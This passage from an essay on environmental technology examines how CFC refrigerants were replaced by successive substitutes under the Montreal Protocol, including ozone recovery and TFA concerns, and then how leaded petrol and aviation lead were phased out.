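| CFCs | End by 1996 | End by 2010 |
| HCFCs | End by 2020 | End by 2030 |
| HFCs | Cut by 85% by 2036 | Cut by 80–85% by 2045–2047 |

There are small exceptions for essential uses and for servicing old equipment.

The later dates for developing countries were part of a bargain. These countries could increase their use of CFCs for some years before the limits applied to them, and since the early 1990s a fund paid for by rich countries has covered the extra cost of switching. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, members agreed in November 2026 to give the fund 695 million dollars for 2027 to 2029, including 335 million left over from earlier years.

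The treaty also bars members from buying CFCs from countries outside it or selling CFCs to them, and the ban later covered products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. A manufacturer could not escape the rules by moving its factory to a country outside the treaty. A country that stayed out would also have lost suppliers and customers, and every country eventually joined.

Under the Montreal Protocol, panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence at least every four years, and the treaty's members have used their findings to decide what to restrict next.

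### What the producers did

DuPont, the largest producer, made roughly a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the 1970s it disputed Molina and Rowland's theory, but promised in advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. It searched for substitutes, then largely gave up around 1980, when new American regulations looked unlikely.

CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and manufacturers switched to propane and butane, which were cheaper. No such ready replacement existed for the CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners.

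In 1986 DuPont said it could have CFC substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it supported an international limit. But in early March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Later that month a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would end production. DuPont and its British rival ICI were selling the main substitute, HFC-134a, by the early 1990s, and carmakers had adopted it by the middle of the decade.

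For refrigeration, the treaty came several years before the substitute. In 1987 chemists believed, with good reason, that they could make one. DuPont also had a commercial reason to want the limit, because the new gases cost far more than CFCs and few customers would have bought them while CFCs were still on sale. Hamilton's complaint that a company will resist any replacement for a profitable product fits DuPont's behaviour up to 1986 quite well, but after that the company stood to profit from the replacement.

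### Four generations of refrigerant

HCFCs, the first substitutes, contain hydrogen as well as chlorine. The hydrogen allows reactive molecules in the lower atmosphere to destroy most of the gas before it reaches the ozone layer. HFCs contain no chlorine. HFOs are HFCs with a double bond between two carbon atoms, which makes them break down within days.

The table lists one gas of each kind. Ozone depletion potential is the amount of ozone a kilogram of the gas destroys, relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. Warming potential is the warming a kilogram causes over a hundred years, relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The last column gives the amount of trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) that forms when a kilogram breaks down.

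| Gas | Ozone depletion potential | Warming potential | Lifetime | TFA from 1 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 12,500 | 102 years | None |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,960 | 12 years | None |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,530 | 14 years | 0.08–0.22 kg |
| HFO-1234yf | 0 | Under 1 | 12 days | About 1 kg |

The ozone figures come from the treaty, and the warming potentials and lifetimes from the UN climate panel's 2021 report. The TFA figures follow from the chemistry. Between 7 and 20 percent of HFC-134a molecules turn into TFA, and nearly all HFO-1234yf molecules do. A molecule of TFA weighs about the same as one of HFO-1234yf, so a kilogram of HFO-1234yf makes about a kilogram of TFA.

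HFCs solved the ozone problem but still warm the planet. CFC-12 warms it about eight times as much per kilogram as HFC-134a, so most of the warming from HFCs is a remnant of an older harm, although people often call it a successor problem. That warming could still have become very large, because demand for cooling keeps rising. If the world had come to use more than eight times as much HFC-134a as it once used CFC-12, the climate benefit of the switch would have disappeared.

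In 2016 the treaty's members met in Kigali and agreed to reduce HFCs too, although HFCs do not damage the ozone layer. By July 2026, 173 of the 198 members had ratified the Kigali Amendment. The amendment phases HFCs down rather than banning them, and most of the remaining use is in countries that started later. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) estimates that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

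Some estimates are higher. The Ozone Secretariat gives a figure of up to 1°C of avoided warming, but this includes the benefit of more efficient cooling appliances. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a briefing from an institute that campaigns for such measures, also includes efficiency gains. It puts avoided emissions at the equivalent of 460 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over four decades, assuming ambitious action on both refrigerants and efficiency. That is about twelve years of fossil-fuel emissions at the current rate.

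HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, has been especially hard to control. It is an even stronger greenhouse gas than CFC-12. Factories are supposed to destroy it as far as practicable, but the air contains more of it than the factories' reports account for. IGSD cites an estimate that it caused 15 percent of the warming from HFCs in 2019. At their November 2026 meeting, members encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily and asked their scientists for further analysis.

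### The acid in the rain

HFO-1234yf has replaced HFC-134a in most new cars in Europe and the United States. This almost eliminates the warming from leaks, but according to the table, each kilogram that escapes produces four to thirteen times as much TFA. Rain washes the acid into rivers, soil and groundwater. No natural process is known to break it down at a useful rate, so it accumulates.

Refrigerants are only one source of TFA. Some pesticides also break down into it, and factories make and release it directly. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA, 2026) discusses it mainly as a product of pesticides. *TFA detected in every blood sample tested from 110 Europeans* (2026), by the campaign group PAN Europe, calls for a ban on all sources, starting with pesticides that contain PFAS, the large family of persistent fluorine compounds that includes TFA.

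The median concentration in those blood samples was 21 nanograms per millilitre, or about a tenth of a milligram in an adult's five litres of blood. PAN Europe says this is among the highest levels yet measured in people. The samples are good evidence that exposure is widespread, but they don't show that anyone has become ill.

European regulators have become more worried about TFA's effects. In June 2026 a committee of the EU's chemicals agency recommended classifying it as toxic to reproduction, with warnings that it may impair fertility and harm an unborn child, according to Terra Daily's *EU agency says 'forever chemical' TFA toxic for human reproduction*. The European Commission will decide what to do about the recommendation. Such a classification describes what a substance can do at some dose, which may be far above what people take in.

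A month later, the food authority cut the acceptable daily intake of TFA to 0.014 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, about 3.5 times lower than before. The Straits Times' *EU watchdog reduces safe level of exposure to ‘forever chemical’ TFA* (2026) reports that the reason was an effect on the thyroid hormone thyroxine. For a person weighing 70 kilograms, the new limit is about 1 milligram a day, the amount in two litres of water containing half a milligram per litre. European tap water usually contains a few micrograms or less per litre, at least a hundred times less than that, although food adds to the intake.

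The argument is therefore mostly about the future. People who think TFA from refrigerants is a minor problem point to this wide margin, and the treaty's own panel on environmental effects has in the past judged the risk low. PAN Europe calls TFA a "planetary" threat. I think its best argument is that TFA persists, because a margin that shrinks every year and can't easily be restored is worth less than the same margin for a substance that disappears. The safe level has also just dropped, and The Straits Times reports that researchers still need to study possible effects on cancer and immunity.

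Broad definitions of PFAS include many refrigerants, and that label matters commercially. According to the Ozone Secretariat's minutes of a July 2026 treaty meeting, a member of the treaty's technology panel knew of only two such definitions in force that could affect controlled gases or their replacements, both in American states. The treaty's scientists have promised a report on how refrigerants turn into TFA and what the acid does to the environment.

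### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The UN's last full scientific assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries keep their current policies. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have come about a third of the way back down since their peak around 2000. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from the US atmospheric agency NOAA.

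The ozone hole varies a great deal from year to year. In 2025 it was one of the smallest in decades. When the hole was at its worst that year, the air over Antarctica was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). In 2024, the figure was 46.1 million.

The hole was large again in 2026, the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season (NOAA, 2026). The polar vortex was unusually strong and wide, so more of the air was cold enough for the ozone-destroying clouds to form. NASA's Paul Newman estimates that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if there had been as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

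Neither year alone proves much. Besides wind and temperature, *Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes* lists wildfire smoke, volcanic eruptions and the solar cycle among the things that affect the hole. Researchers have to separate all of these from the treaty's effect.

Susan Solomon and colleagues tried this in 2016 by looking at September, when the hole is opening and the weather interferes less than it does in October. They found that the September hole had shrunk by about 4 million square kilometres since 2000. In their model, falling chlorine accounted for more than half of this. In 2025 Peidong Wang, Solomon and colleagues used models to work out the pattern that falling chlorine should leave in the ozone across heights and months, then looked for it in satellite data. By 2018 the match was too close for natural variation to explain, at 95 percent confidence.

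Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* quotes the WMO's view that a later start to the ozone hole is "a robust indication of initial recovery". But the 2025 hole started relatively early and stayed small, so the start date is probably a more useful sign over many years than in a single year.

### The world without the treaty

A shrinking hole still doesn't show how much damage the treaty prevented. To estimate that, researchers simulate a world without it. In the best-known attempt, published in 2009, Newman and colleagues at NASA used a model in which chemistry, winds and temperature affect one another. They let ozone-depleting substances increase by 3 percent a year, which doubles them about every 23 years, and compared the result with a world that had the treaty.

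By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17 percent of its ozone, relative to 1980. By 2065 it had lost 67 percent, and people in a city like Washington would have burned after about five minutes in the summer sun. Paul Young and colleagues added plants to a similar simulation in 2021. The extra ultraviolet light stunted the plants, which then absorbed less carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide left in the air, together with the warming from the CFCs themselves, made the simulated world about 2.5°C hotter by the end of the century than it would otherwise have been.

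These frightening numbers depend on the hard-to-believe assumption that people would keep buying more CFCs for decades while the sun burned them faster every year. Some governments would have acted eventually, as the United States did with spray cans nine years before the treaty. Simulations that stop earlier depend less on this assumption. For example, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the Antarctic hole would have been 40 percent larger by 2013 without the treaty.

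Even a fraction of the worst case would have been very bad. IGSD says the ozone layer's recovery is preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer.

### The factories that went back to CFC-11

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so someone was evidently making CFC-11 again without reporting it.

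The measurements also showed roughly where the CFC-11 was coming from. The difference in concentration between the two hemispheres had widened, so the source was in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, high CFC-11 readings tended to coincide with other pollutants typical of eastern Asia.

Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source the following year, using two stations closer to it, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. The readings jumped when the wind blew from certain parts of China. The team ran wind models backwards from each reading and traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of new emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was around half of the global increase, or somewhat more. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and several admitted using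 CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

China inspected factories and shut down illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back to about their earlier level. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, a modelling study, found that the effect on ozone up to that point had probably been very small. The effect would be greater if the factories had put most of the gas into foam, which releases it slowly over decades. In a scenario where they had made about six times as much gas as had escaped so far, and took ten years to stop, the ozone hole recovered two years later than it otherwise would have.

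This episode is good evidence that the fix works only with monitoring and enforcement. The substitute had been on the market for years and the ban was complete, but making CFC-11 was still profitable. The illegal production ended because scientists had been collecting air samples since long before anyone suspected a crime, and because a government was willing to act on the results. It also took some luck, since the monitoring station on Jeju is downwind of Shandong and large parts of the world have no such station.

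Members of the treaty know this, and at their November 2026 meeting they discussed building more stations, particularly in the global South. They could not agree on how host countries would run them and decided nothing. The existing network is also shrinking. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

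### The larger leak is legal

The illegal factories attracted most of the attention but played a minor role in delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Scientists often date the recovery by the year in which chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere return to their 1980 level. In 2006 they expected this in 2049, but by 2022 they expected it in 2066. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* describes a study, led by Megan Lickley, of why the date moved. The study attributed some of the change to better estimates of how long the gases last, and much of the rest to gas that companies had produced lawfully, including CFCs still leaking from old appliances and foam.

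Ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, or raw material for other products, may delay recovery again. The treaty has never restricted this use, because experts in the 1990s thought that only 0.5 percent of the chemicals would escape and that the use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, estimate that 3.6 percent escapes for most of these chemicals, and report that their use as feedstock rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. If nothing changes, they expect recovery in 2073 instead of 2066, a delay of seven years, compared with two in the worst CFC-11 scenario above.

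Factories use one of these chemicals, carbon tetrachloride, to make HFOs, and growing HFO production is the main reason its use has been rising by 4 to 5 percent a year. The newest substitute is therefore slowing the ozone layer's recovery from the damage done by CFCs, which is awkward for the ecomodernist story.

A rough calculation shows how much the zero in the HFO row of the table leaves out. Where factories make HFO-1234yf from carbon tetrachloride, each kilogram requires at least 1.35 kilograms of it. Reimann and colleagues estimate that 4.3 percent of carbon tetrachloride escapes, and the treaty gives it an ozone depletion potential of 1.1. The hidden ozone cost is then

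1.35 × 0.043 × 1.1 ≈ 0.06

This is about the same as releasing a kilogram of HCFC-22, which the treaty is phasing out because it harms the ozone layer. The estimate uses an average leak rate, and a good factory would leak much less. If only 0.5 percent escaped, as the experts originally assumed, the figure would fall below 0.01. Reducing leaks therefore looks like a cheap remedy, and it requires no new molecule. But members postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

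The same leaks also warm the planet. The University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* puts these emissions at about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by mid-century, comparable to France's current carbon dioxide emissions.

The treaty also doesn't cover some ozone-depleting chemicals. Emissions of dichloromethane, a short-lived solvent, rose quickly in China during the 2010s. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* estimates that global emissions sustained at their 2019 level could delay Antarctic ozone recovery by about five years.

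### Smaller problems, or a chain without an end?

An ecomodernist can point to the first two columns of the table, where almost everything improves. HCFC-22 does about a twentieth of the ozone damage of CFC-12, and HFC-134a does none. The warming potential falls from 12,500 to less than 1. Even counting the leaks from making HFOs, the damage per kilogram is far below that of CFC-12. Any estimate of r for these two harms will be well below 1.

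A follower of Ellul would point to the last column, where the first two gases make no TFA, the third makes some and the fourth turns into it almost completely. TFA is also the table's clearest example of a problem introduced by a substitute, because CFC-12 did not cause it. After nearly a century and four generations of gas, regulators are again asking whether the latest one is safe.

The table can't give a total because acid in groundwater and ozone loss have no common unit, but a rough comparison is possible. On present evidence, TFA exposure is below the level that regulators consider safe, while uncontrolled CFCs were on course to cause millions of cancers. The toxicology would have to be very wrong for TFA to be the greater harm. I am less sure the comparison will hold in fifty years, because TFA will stay in the water, whereas chlorine leaves the stratosphere once people stop releasing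 it.

The successive fixes have also made progress, at least for ozone, because the chlorine that causes the hole has been falling for a quarter of a century. Much of the work will eventually end, since the old foam will run out of CFCs. Monitoring may have to continue for as long as people can make money from a banned gas.

Refrigeration doesn't require newly invented molecules. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and an East German manufacturer put isobutane in a household refrigerator, and it is now standard in Europe. Supermarkets increasingly use carbon dioxide, and industrial cold stores have continued to use ammonia. None of these gases harms the ozone layer or turns into TFA, and they cause little or no warming. They are also much like the gases that Midgley wanted to remove from kitchens. Isobutane is flammable and ammonia is toxic enough to kill, but a modern refrigerator is well sealed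 and holds less isobutane than a camping-stove cartridge. A leak would endanger the people in the room, but the harm would be apparent immediately rather than fifty years later.

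## Was it the technology or the law? Lead in petrol

Before he made CFCs, Thomas Midgley developed leaded petrol for General Motors to stop engine knock, and it poisoned people for most of a century. Leaded petrol fits Ellul's escalation claim well, since it did far more harm than the problem it solved. Getting rid of it was one of the great successes of environmental policy. New technology and new laws both played a part, so ecomodernists and their critics can each cite the phase-out in support of their view.

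### A cheap cure for knock

Knock happens when the last of the fuel and air in a cylinder gets so hot and compressed that it explodes before the flame from the spark arrives. Compressing the mixture more gets more power from each litre of fuel but makes knock more likely, so knock limited engine performance in the early 1920s. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock.

In December 1921, after trying iodine, aniline and many other substances, Midgley's team found that tetraethyl lead stopped knock at less than one part in a thousand. It burns to fine particles of lead oxide, which interrupt the reactions that cause the early explosion. The lead also fouled the engine, so chemists added compounds of bromine and chlorine to carry it out through the exhaust and into the air.

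Ethanol also prevents knock, and Midgley had tested it. But it had to make up at least a tenth of the fuel, and nobody could patent it. Rao's *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism*, a review of Vaclav Smil's book on failed inventions, reports Smil's explanation that General Motors favoured lead because it could not have controlled an ethanol industry. The company even said there was no alternative.

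*The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) gives a kinder explanation, that refiners chose lead because it was cheap and people were ignorant of its dangers. Lead was cheap, but the ignorance is hard to believe. In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive, and more than thirty others became seriously ill. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, warned that exhaust fumes could harm the public.

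The manufacturers suspended sales in 1925 while the government investigated. Its committee examined 252 men over a few months and found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and asked for further research at public expense, but Congress never funded it.

For about forty years, most research on leaded petrol came from Robert Kehoe, who was funded by the lead industry and was a medical adviser to the company that sold the additive. Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested, including Mexican villagers who lived far from any traffic. He concluded that some lead in the body was natural, and that it did no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so their lead levels were not evidence of a natural level.

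### Lead in ice and teeth

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, disproved Kehoe's idea of a natural level. In the 1950s Patterson was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from dust, skin and air kept contaminating his samples. He had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory to arrive at an age of about 4.55 billion years.

Patterson then used the same methods on seawater, snow and people. In 1965 he argued that Kehoe had mistaken the usual level of lead for the natural one, and that the average American carried about a hundred times as much lead as people would without industry. Four years later he and his colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's snow had increased roughly 200-fold since 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940.

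This showed that people were contaminated, but not that the lead hurt them. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues published a study of children in two towns near Boston. A blood test mainly reflects recent exposure, so they collected milk teeth, which store lead for years. Children with the most lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least, even after allowing for factors such as the parents' education and the mother's IQ. Critics, some of whom worked for the lead industry, accused Needleman of misconduct. Investigators found errors but no misconduct.

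Later studies strengthened his conclusion. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined data on 1,333 children from seven studies that had followed them from infancy. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of about four IQ points, and a further rise to 20 was associated with a loss of only about two more. The first few micrograms therefore seem to do the most damage, at levels far below the one Kehoe thought safe. These studies were observational, and children with more lead are often poorer, so the exact figures are uncertain. However, lead also impairs learning in laboratory animals, where poverty can't explain the effect.

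### The converter

Lead first came under pressure because it ruined catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases as they pass over a thin layer of platinum and similar metals. Lead coats the metal and stops it working. The converters were carmakers' best hope of meeting the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required them to cut the main ingredients of smog by about 90 percent. General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol, now asked oil companies to take the lead out.

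From July 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required most filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. New cars with converters had a filler inlet too narrow for the nozzle of a leaded pump. Weinberg wanted this kind of fix, which didn't rely on drivers to choose the right pump. Some drivers still used leaded petrol in these cars, probably because it cost about 7 cents a gallon less.

Rao quotes Smil's view that the phase-out had more to do with smog than with lead's effects on health. This is true of the 1970s. Leaded petrol would eventually have disappeared as old cars wore out, even if lead had been harmless. But Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that limits on refineries accounted for about 36 percent of the fall in petrol lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. Evidence about health was the main reason for the strictest of those limits.

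### Buying and selling the right to use lead

The limits applied to each refinery's average over three months. Kerr and Newell (2001), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, list the main steps.

| From | Limit in grams of lead per US gallon |
|---|---|
| Before regulation | None (typically about 3) |
| October 1979 | 0.5, averaged over leaded and unleaded petrol |
| November 1982 | 1.1 in leaded petrol |
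| July 1985 | 0.5 in leaded petrol |
| January 1986 | 0.1 in leaded petrol |
| January 1996 | Complete ban in motor vehicles |

The 1979 limit had a large loophole, because a refinery could meet it by producing more unleaded petrol without removing any lead from the leaded kind. Small refineries also had weaker limits until 1983.

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the rules on lead. Small refineries wanted this because they often lacked the equipment to make high-octane petrol without lead. Several large refineries had already bought the equipment, and realised that they would lose their advantage if the government exempted their competitors. New evidence about lead's effects on health made the rules even harder to relax.

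The EPA responded by letting refineries trade the right to use lead. Suppose the limit is 1.1 grams of lead per gallon. A large refinery that makes 100 million gallons is allowed 110 million grams, but it uses only 0.6 grams per gallon, or 60 million grams. It sells the right to the other 50 million grams to a small refinery that makes 50 million gallons. The small refinery can now use 105 million grams instead of 55 million, or 2.1 grams per gallon. Together they use 165 million grams in 150 million gallons, which still averages 1.1 grams per gallon.

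At first these rights cost less than a cent per gram. In 1985 refineries could also save rights for later, and they saved rights to 10.6 billion grams, more than the EPA had expected. By 1987 they were trading rights to more than half of the lead they used. Newell and Rogers report that trading and saving cut the industry's costs by hundreds of millions of dollars.

Adding alcohol to leaded petrol dilutes the lead, and large filling stations discovered that they could do this and sell the rights they had "saved" under the scheme. About 600 of these blenders had joined by early 1986. Their reports contained so many mistakes that they jammed the agency's computer system, and some sellers of invalid rights disappeared before anyone caught them.

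*Leading the Charge*, a study of the scheme's politics, argues that the scheme's most important effect was to produce agreement. Supporters of emissions trading had promoted it as a way to relieve companies of regulation, but here it helped to justify a strict rule. Trading therefore looks like a good example of a social invention, in Weinberg's terms, that made a technical change easier to accept.

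### Did the rules make refiners invest?

Refiners replaced much of the lead with isomerisation, a process that rearranges straight molecules of pentane and hexane into branched ones, which resist knock much better. It was new in the early 1970s and its main use was to raise octane, so its spread is a good measure of how refiners responded to the loss of lead.

Kerr and Newell followed nearly every refinery in the United States, 378 in all, from 1971 to 1995. For each year, they estimated the chance that a refinery without isomerisation would install it. They measured the strictness of the rules by combining the limit on leaded petrol with the share of unleaded petrol in each region. A 10 percent increase in strictness was associated with an increase of about 40 percent in the chance of installation. They conclude that the need to replace the octane that lead had provided could explain virtually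 all of the investment in isomerisation.

The equipment also became about 30 percent cheaper over the period. Kerr and Newell estimated that a 10 percent fall in price raised the rate of installation by 23 percent. This effect is large but was not statistically significant, so their data neither establish nor rule out an important role for cheaper technology.

What they call regulation includes the growing number of cars with catalytic converters. Their finding is therefore strong evidence that refiners would not have installed the equipment without demand for unleaded octane, but weaker evidence about which rule created that demand.

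### Was it worth it?

Before tightening the limit to 0.1 grams, the EPA estimated what this would cost and save. Newell and Rogers give the figures for 1986.

| Effect | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Medical care and remedial teaching for children | 600 |
| Less harm from other exhaust pollutants | 222 |
| Lower car maintenance | 900 |
| Better fuel economy | 200 |
| Less high blood pressure, heart disease and stroke | Over 5,000 |
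| **Cost of replacing the lead** | **608** |

The largest benefit was the least certain, because it depended on a link between lead and blood pressure in middle-aged men that researchers had only recently found. Without that benefit, the total was still about three times the cost. Leaded petrol corroded exhausts and spark plugs, and the savings on maintenance and fuel alone, 1,100 million dollars, were larger than the cost. For children's lost intelligence, the agency counted only the cost of treating and teaching the worst affected.

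Cutting lead in petrol quickly lowered the lead in people's blood. National surveys found that the average American's blood lead fell from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre between early 1976 and early 1980, closely following the fall in petrol lead. Among children aged one to five, the average fell about 95 percent, from 15.2 in 1976–1980 to 0.83 in 2011–2016.

Other sources of lead declined too. Manufacturers stopped using lead solder in food cans, and the US government banned lead in household paint in 1978. An experiment in northern Italy in the late 1970s measured petrol's contribution more directly. Refiners switched to lead from an Australian mine, which had an unusual mixture of isotopes, and researchers looked for that mixture in people's blood. In Turin, about a quarter of the lead in blood came from petrol. This is probably an underestimate, because some lead from older petrol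 would have remained in soil, dust and food.

In 2002 Scott Grosse and colleagues estimated that American children in the late 1990s had IQs 2.2 to 4.7 points higher than they would have had with the blood lead levels of the late 1970s, and that each point raised lifetime earnings by 1.76 to 2.38 percent. Together these figures imply an earnings gain of about 4 to 11 percent, which came to between 110 and 319 billion dollars for the 3.8 million children born in a single year. The total includes the gains from removing lead from cans and paint, but even a small part of the low figure would far exceed what refiners spent.

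A 2011 study by Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield estimated that phasing out leaded petrol was worth 2.4 trillion dollars a year worldwide, and that it prevented 58 million crimes annually. The study extrapolated from a few well-studied countries. Several researchers have argued that lead makes children more impulsive and that its removal explains much of the fall in crime since the 1990s. In 2022 Anthony Higney and colleagues combined 542 estimates from 24 studies and found that journals had favoured results showing a large effect. After correcting for this, they attributed 7 to 28 percent of the fall in American homicide to lower lead exposure. That would still be a large benefit, but most of the fall needs another explanation.

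### The last countries

By 2002 several rich countries had ended the sale of leaded petrol, but more than a hundred countries still used it. That year the UN Environment Programme started a partnership with governments, oil companies and carmakers to end its use everywhere. The partnership paid for blood tests, answered drivers' fears about older engines and helped governments plan the change. Sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using leaded petrol by the beginning of 2006.

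The remaining countries took longer, and not always for technical reasons. In 2010 Innospec, a British-based manufacturer of the additive, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after Midgley's discovery.

### What replaced the octane?

Newell and Rogers estimate that isomerisation supplied about 40 percent of the missing octane in the final American phase-down. Other refinery processes supplied most of another 30 percent, and additives such as MTBE (methyl tertiary-butyl ether) supplied about a third.

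One of these refinery processes, reforming, produces aromatics, ring-shaped molecules with high octane. They include benzene, which causes leukaemia. Replacing lead created a new problem to the extent that refiners made more benzene to do it. But refiners can remove most of the benzene, and a working converter destroys much of what reaches the exhaust. European rules cut the permitted share of benzene in petrol from 5 percent to 1 percent in 2000, and American refiners have had to average 0.62 percent since 2011.

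MTBE caused more trouble. It dissolves easily in water and breaks down slowly, so it travelled further than the rest of the fuel when underground petrol tanks leaked. Even a few parts per billion can make water taste of turpentine. In 1996 the city of Santa Monica in California lost about half its water supply after finding MTBE in its wells.

Removing lead was only partly to blame for the MTBE in wells. Refiners used most of the MTBE in the 1990s, when another law required petrol in smoggy cities to contain oxygen, which MTBE supplied. American refiners stopped using it in 2006, after several states had banned it and Congress had dropped the oxygen requirement. The contaminated wells still needed expensive treatment, but this was a far smaller problem than lead poisoning in nearly every child in the country.

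Refiners mostly replaced MTBE with ethanol, the alternative General Motors had rejected eighty years earlier. American petrol is now about a tenth ethanol, and making it takes more than a third of the country's maize. Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated in 2022 that, counting the effects of ploughing new land, maize ethanol is no better for the climate than petrol and may be considerably worse. Congress required far more ethanol than octane alone would have needed, largely to help farmers and reduce oil imports, so again most of this did not result from removing lead.

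### Lead that stayed behind

Lead doesn't decay, so much of what cars emitted is still in the soil beside busy roads. In 2024 Gabriel Filippelli and colleagues found that about a quarter of 15,595 soil samples from American homes contained more than 200 parts per million of lead, the EPA's new guideline for residential soil. Some of this came from old paint and smelters. Wind and traffic stir the lead back into the air. In London, where leaded petrol was no longer sold by 2000, researchers found that up to 40 percent of the lead in airborne particles in 2014–2018 was probably left over from it.

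All this is left over from the original harm, and unleaded petrol did not cause it. Cleaning it up would be very expensive, because people would have to cover or dig out the soil one garden at a time. No one can undo the harm to people who grew up with leaded petrol. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 points each.

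### The planes that still use lead

Airborne lead in the United States has fallen by 99 percent since 1980, according to Popular Science's *Small planes are still spewing toxic lead across the US, EPA says*. Small aircraft with piston engines now emit up to 70 percent of the lead that remains, according to Georgetown Law's *At Last, EPA Prepares to Regulate Lead in Aircraft Emissions*. The FAA's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) reports that about 175,000 of these aircraft are still flying and that they burned roughly 180 million gallons of leaded fuel in 2023. The fuel contains at most about 2.1 grams of lead per gallon, so they burned at most 380 tonnes of lead, less than 0.2 percent of what American cars burned each year around 1970.

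The national total is little comfort to people living near an airport. *San Diego airport leads U.S. in lead pollution. 30 schools are near* (Salata, 2026) reports that nobody is running targeted tests in the neighbourhoods around the airport with the worst lead pollution. *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the same airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years, although it also offered unleaded fuel.

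Lead is harder to remove from aircraft fuel than from car fuel. An engine failure in the air can kill, some engines need very high octane, and small aircraft stay in use for decades. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has concluded that no unleaded fuel can replace the leaded one in every respect. Cheaper, lower-octane unleaded fuels suit most low-performance engines but not the powerful ones.

Three high-octane unleaded fuels are now competing to replace leaded aviation petrol. The FAA approved one of them, G100UL, for all spark-ignition aeroplane engines in 2022, according to the pilots' association AOPA. Campaigners therefore say alternatives already exist. Earthjustice's *Comments on the Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* describes them as approved for nearly all piston aircraft.

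*Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* (Ryan, 2026) explains that even after a fuel is approved, every aircraft will need at least a new placard, revised instructions and a logbook entry, and some will need new parts. Pilots can mix each candidate unleaded fuel with leaded fuel, but no manufacturer supports mixing its fuel with a rival's. If different regions choose different fuels, a pilot could land somewhere that has no fuel safe to add to the tank.

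In 2023 the EPA formally found that lead from aircraft endangers public health. The finding didn't ban leaded fuel, but it obliges the FAA to set fuel standards that control or eliminate those emissions, according to EPA's *Regulations for Lead Emissions from Aircraft*. In 2024 Congress set a goal of ending leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, but it also told airports not to restrict the fuel before then unless a replacement meets certain conditions.

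Alaska has until 2032, because many villages depend on small planes and receive their fuel by barge once a year. Many of its rural airports have only one tank, so they can't easily stock both fuels during the change (Ryan, 2026, *GAO Seeks Alaska Pilots’ Input on Unleaded Avgas*). The FAA won't have a full schedule until late 2027, and its deputy administrator has called the current one aggressive (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*).

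### Taking something out

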